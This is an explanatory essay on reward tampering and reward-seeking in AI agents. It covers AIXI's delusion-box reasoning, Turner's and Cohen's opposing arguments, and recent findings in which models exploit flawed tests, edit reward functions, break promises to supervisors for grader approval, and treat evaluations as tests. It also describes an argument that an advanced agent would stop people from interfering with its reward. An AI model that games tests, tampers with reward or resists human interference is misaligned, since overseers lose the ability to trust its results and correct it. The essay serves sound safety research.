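Suppose a Q-learner controls the water valve and maximizes only its next reward. Opening the valve gives a reward of 0.8, and jamming the gauge gives 1. After each action, the learner moves its estimate for that action a tenth of the way toward the reward it got. If its estimate for jamming starts at 0, it has to jam the gauge 16 times through random exploration for that estimate to pass 0.8. A universal agent with an accurate model of the gauge would jam it at its first opportunity.

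A good planner can have a model that includes no way to tamper with its reward. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, searches through future positions for a win, so its search does aim at winning. But its model contains only the board and the rules, so no plan it considers could alter the record of who won.

### Why AIXI might never find the box

An agent that doubts there is a delusion box has to explore to find it. In 2010, a year before the delusion-box paper, Orseau proved that AIXI can stop exploring too early and follow a worse course of action forever.

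The two levers show how this happens. The left lever always gives a reward of 0.5, and the right one has given 0 every time the agent tried it. Suppose the agent counts the next 100 rewards equally, and one more pull of the right lever would show whether it now gives 1. Compared with pulling left, a failed pull loses 0.5 and a successful one gains 50 over the 100 rewards, so the agent pulls right only while it thinks the chance of success is above 1 in 101.

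AIXI can't stay that optimistic for long. By Hutter's bound on prediction errors, the probabilities that AIXI gives to wrong predictions add up to at most about 69 in a world whose program is 100 bits long. Each failed pull adds at least 1/101 to this total, so AIXI makes at most about 7,000 of them and then pulls left forever.

Suppose a second world is identical up to the last failed pull, but its right lever gives a reward of 1 from then on. AIXI has had the same experience in both worlds, so it acts the same way in both. In the second world it misses out on 0.5 reward at every step and never finds out. If the right lever were a delusion box that started working late, AIXI would never use it.

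The prior can have a stronger effect. Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that for any computable policy, AIXI's prior can be defined using a programming language that makes AIXI follow that policy as long as it expects more than some small amount of reward from doing so. They called such a prior dogmatic. Suppose the policy is to do honest work for 0.5 per step and never touch the box, and the prior gives 99.9% of its weight to worlds where any departure from the policy leads to a reward of 0 forever. Departing is worth at most 0.001 per step, so the agent never departs and never gets evidence that the predicted reward of 0 is wrong.

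A different language would produce an AIXI that uses the box at the first opportunity. When an agent only predicts, the choice of language adds a limited number of errors, which more data eventually corrects. AIXI's actions also determine what data it gets, so a bad prior can keep it from getting the data that would correct that prior. The 2011 claim about reward maximizers therefore requires a reasonable prior and enough exploration. Ring and Orseau assumed both when they supposed that the agent was already confident about the box.

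### What reward does during training

For trained systems, the most important assumption is that the agent maximizes reward by definition. Many training methods use reward only to decide how to change the network. Suppose the valve controller is a network that jams the gauge with probability $p$ and otherwise opens the valve. A single adjustable number, $\theta$, sets the probability through $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. In a basic policy-gradient method, which makes actions more likely when they earn more reward, the average change after each action is

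$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, p\,(1-p)\,(r_{\text{jam}} - r_{\text{open}})$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate. The factor $p$ means that training strengthens jamming only in proportion to how often the network already does it. With rewards of 1 and 0.8 and a learning rate of 0.1, a network that starts out jamming one time in a hundred reaches even odds after about 5,400 actions. One that starts at one in a million needs about 50 million.

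In 2022 the alignment researcher Alex Turner argued from this picture that trained systems would not, in general, come to want reward. He gives the example of a robot that people train by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a bin. The robot's network is processing trash and bins as it does this, so training strengthens the computations that deal with them. If the robot later learns what the button does, it has no reason to press it. It could also foresee that pressing the button would turn it into a robot that presses buttons and leaves the trash. Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent keeps its goal by the same reasoning.

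Training selects for high reward, but Turner argued that this need not produce systems that seek reward, because training selects just as strongly for anything that reliably goes along with reward. Evolution selected for passing on genes, yet few people make that their main aim. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) give an example from machine learning in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. Researchers rewarded a game-playing agent for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right.

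Theorems showing that reinforcement learning converges on the policy with the highest reward typically require the learner to keep trying every action. Turner pointed out that a real machine that did this would soon destroy itself, and Cohen, Catt and Hutter had already proved a similar result for asymptotically optimal agents. Turner agreed that AIXI would wirehead, but denied that real training leads toward AIXI.

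### The case that advanced agents would intervene

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, by Cohen, Hutter and Osborne from the same year, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It concerns any advanced agent that learns about its goal from what it observes.

Suppose the valve controller is deciding whether its reward tracks the water in the pipe or the gauge reading. Both hypotheses fit the data as long as the gauge works. If the controller jams the gauge and gets a 1 from a dry pipe, it can rule out the water hypothesis, but no experiment can rule out the gauge hypothesis, because every reward reaches the controller through the gauge. Jamming the gauge loses at most 0.8 of reward, once, and if the gauge hypothesis is right, the controller gains 0.2 at every later step. Over 1,000 steps, the test is worthwhile if the controller gives the gauge hypothesis a probability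 of more than 0.4%.

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne rest the general argument on six assumptions, each of which could fail for some agents.

| Assumption about a sufficiently advanced agent | Where it could fail |
|---|---|
| It forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as people do | An agent that never needs to ask where its reward comes from |
| It weighs the costs and benefits of learning rationally | An agent that must stay close to what a person would do |
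| It has no strong built-in bias against the hypothesis that reward is just the signal | An agent that has only ever seen chessboards |
| Testing that hypothesis costs it little | An agent that cares only about a short episode |
| With enough possible actions, it can probably do anything that no theoretical argument rules out | An agent in a sealed room, like BoMAI |
| It can beat a weaker opponent whenever winning is possible | An agent that isn't yet more capable than people |

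The last two assumptions extend the argument from tampering to catastrophe. An agent that wants to secure its reward for a long time has a reason to stop people from interfering, and under these assumptions it would succeed.

Cohen's answer to Turner was that some tasks can't be done well without deliberately pursuing reward. For example, a system might have to play one unfamiliar video game after another, with 50 attempts at each. To do well, it must treat the score as evidence of what counts as success, test its guesses and act on the best one. Someone predicting its behavior doesn't need to know whether it wants the score for its own sake. Cohen also gave little weight to the fact that most people don't wirehead, because people have many innate drives and didn't get all their goals from reward.

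This answer is convincing about the score inside the game but weaker on whether the system would edit the scoreboard, since it might consider doing so and reject the idea. One critic compared this to a monk who knows that narcotics would feel better than any meditation, and refuses them because they would change what he cares about. Cohen's conclusion follows only if the system takes seriously the possibility that its goal is the number on the scoreboard, and this is where the assumption about built-in bias matters most.

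However, an agent could tamper without wanting reward. In Turner's essay, Quintin Pope remarks that an AI would probably want control of the reward button anyway, to stop people from using it to change its values. An agent with any stable goal could have this reason.

### How the dispute has moved

Critics objected that Turner's argument applies only to learners that don't plan. Turner had largely accepted this limit, saying that the essay was about model-free policy-gradient methods and that the amount of search a system does when it acts is probably the key factor. Another objection was that researchers keep whichever training methods score best across many tasks. This could favor systems that are good at working out what earns a high score, even if no single update favors them.

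Language models changed the argument more, because they learn about reward, graders and cheating from text before reinforcement learning begins. In the formula above, $p$ may therefore start at one in a hundred instead of one in a million. Turner had reasoned that a network early in training wouldn't know what reward was, so training could hardly strengthen thoughts about it. By 2025 Turner had withdrawn that part of the argument and considered reward-seeking more likely than before.

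Turner still predicted that ordinary reinforcement learning would not produce a system that primarily pursues its reward signal, and proposed a test for such a system. When it could either finish a task or get more reward, but not both, it would have to choose the reward in over 70% of cases across varied tasks. It would also have to try to influence the reward signal. The test excludes systems that were trained or told to maximize reward. This is close to testing whether training can produce Ring and Orseau's reward learner.

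*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* puts the rival predictions in one framework. Several motives can produce behavior that reinforcement learning rewards highly. One valve controller might want water, another reward, and a third to be kept in service. While the gauge is tamper-proof and the operator is watching, all three pump water, so the operator can't tell them apart by their training scores. If the gauge later becomes easy to jam, only the controller that wants reward has a direct reason to jam it.

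Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) considers reward-seeking a natural hypothesis because the goal is simple and requires no extra reasoning, whereas the controller that wants to stay in service first has to work out that high scores will keep it there. But the same two properties also make closely related motives plausible, so they don't single out reward-seeking. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* adds that the model leaves out what happens when an AI reflects on its own motives. That is a serious gap for this dispute, because both Turner's robot and the monk turn down reward after reflecting on what it would do to them.

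### What current models do

People use "reward hacking" for behaviors with quite different implications:

- **Exploiting a flawed test.** A model writes a program that outputs the answers the tests check for. The grader works as its designers built it, but they built it badly. Ring and Orseau's robot that circles for reward is an early example.
- **Altering the grading process.** A model edits the grading script or the stored score, as an agent does with a delusion box.
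- **Wanting reward as such.** A model prefers reward without the task to the task without reward.

The 2011 results about reward maximizers concern the last two together. They assume an agent that wants reward for its own sake, and conclude that the agent will alter the process that delivers the reward. They don't show that training creates such an agent, and a model can exploit a flawed test without wanting reward for its own sake. As Højmark and colleagues point out, it might just have learned to skip difficult tests.

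Current models do exploit flawed tests. When the evaluation group METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026, the model put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests. Its cheating rate was the highest METR had detected in any public model with that setup. There is less evidence of models altering the grading process. In a 2024 Anthropic experiment that Turner cites, models trained on increasingly exploitable tasks edited their own reward function, but in well under 1% of trials. In *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* (2026), models often learned to exploit deliberate loopholes in four training games, one of which involved reward tampering.

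The most direct evidence on whether trained models seek reward comes from Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from partway through a training run without safety training and fine-tuned copies on invented documents. Some copies were taught that the grader rewarded finishing tasks at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and others were taught the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed for its task. In a version from late in training, copies taught that the grader rewarded finishing broke the promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% for copies taught that it rewarded honesty. The gap was much smaller in an earlier version, at 40% and 24%.

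This is evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model give more weight to its grader's approval, which weakens the broad form of Turner's claim. It doesn't meet Turner's test, because the model sought the grader's approval and did not take over the reward signal. The measure also can't distinguish a model that pursues approval for its own sake from one that pursues it as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification.

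Asking the model doesn't settle this. In a discussion of *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, a researcher who had studied o3 rejected the common view that o3 just wanted reward within each episode, and wrote "we can't tell what it is". An honesty test would normally come next, but in almost any interaction the model reasoned at length about what the test was really for. Højmark and colleagues had a similar problem with GPT-5.5, which treated a conflict between user and grader as a test and wrote the code the user wanted.
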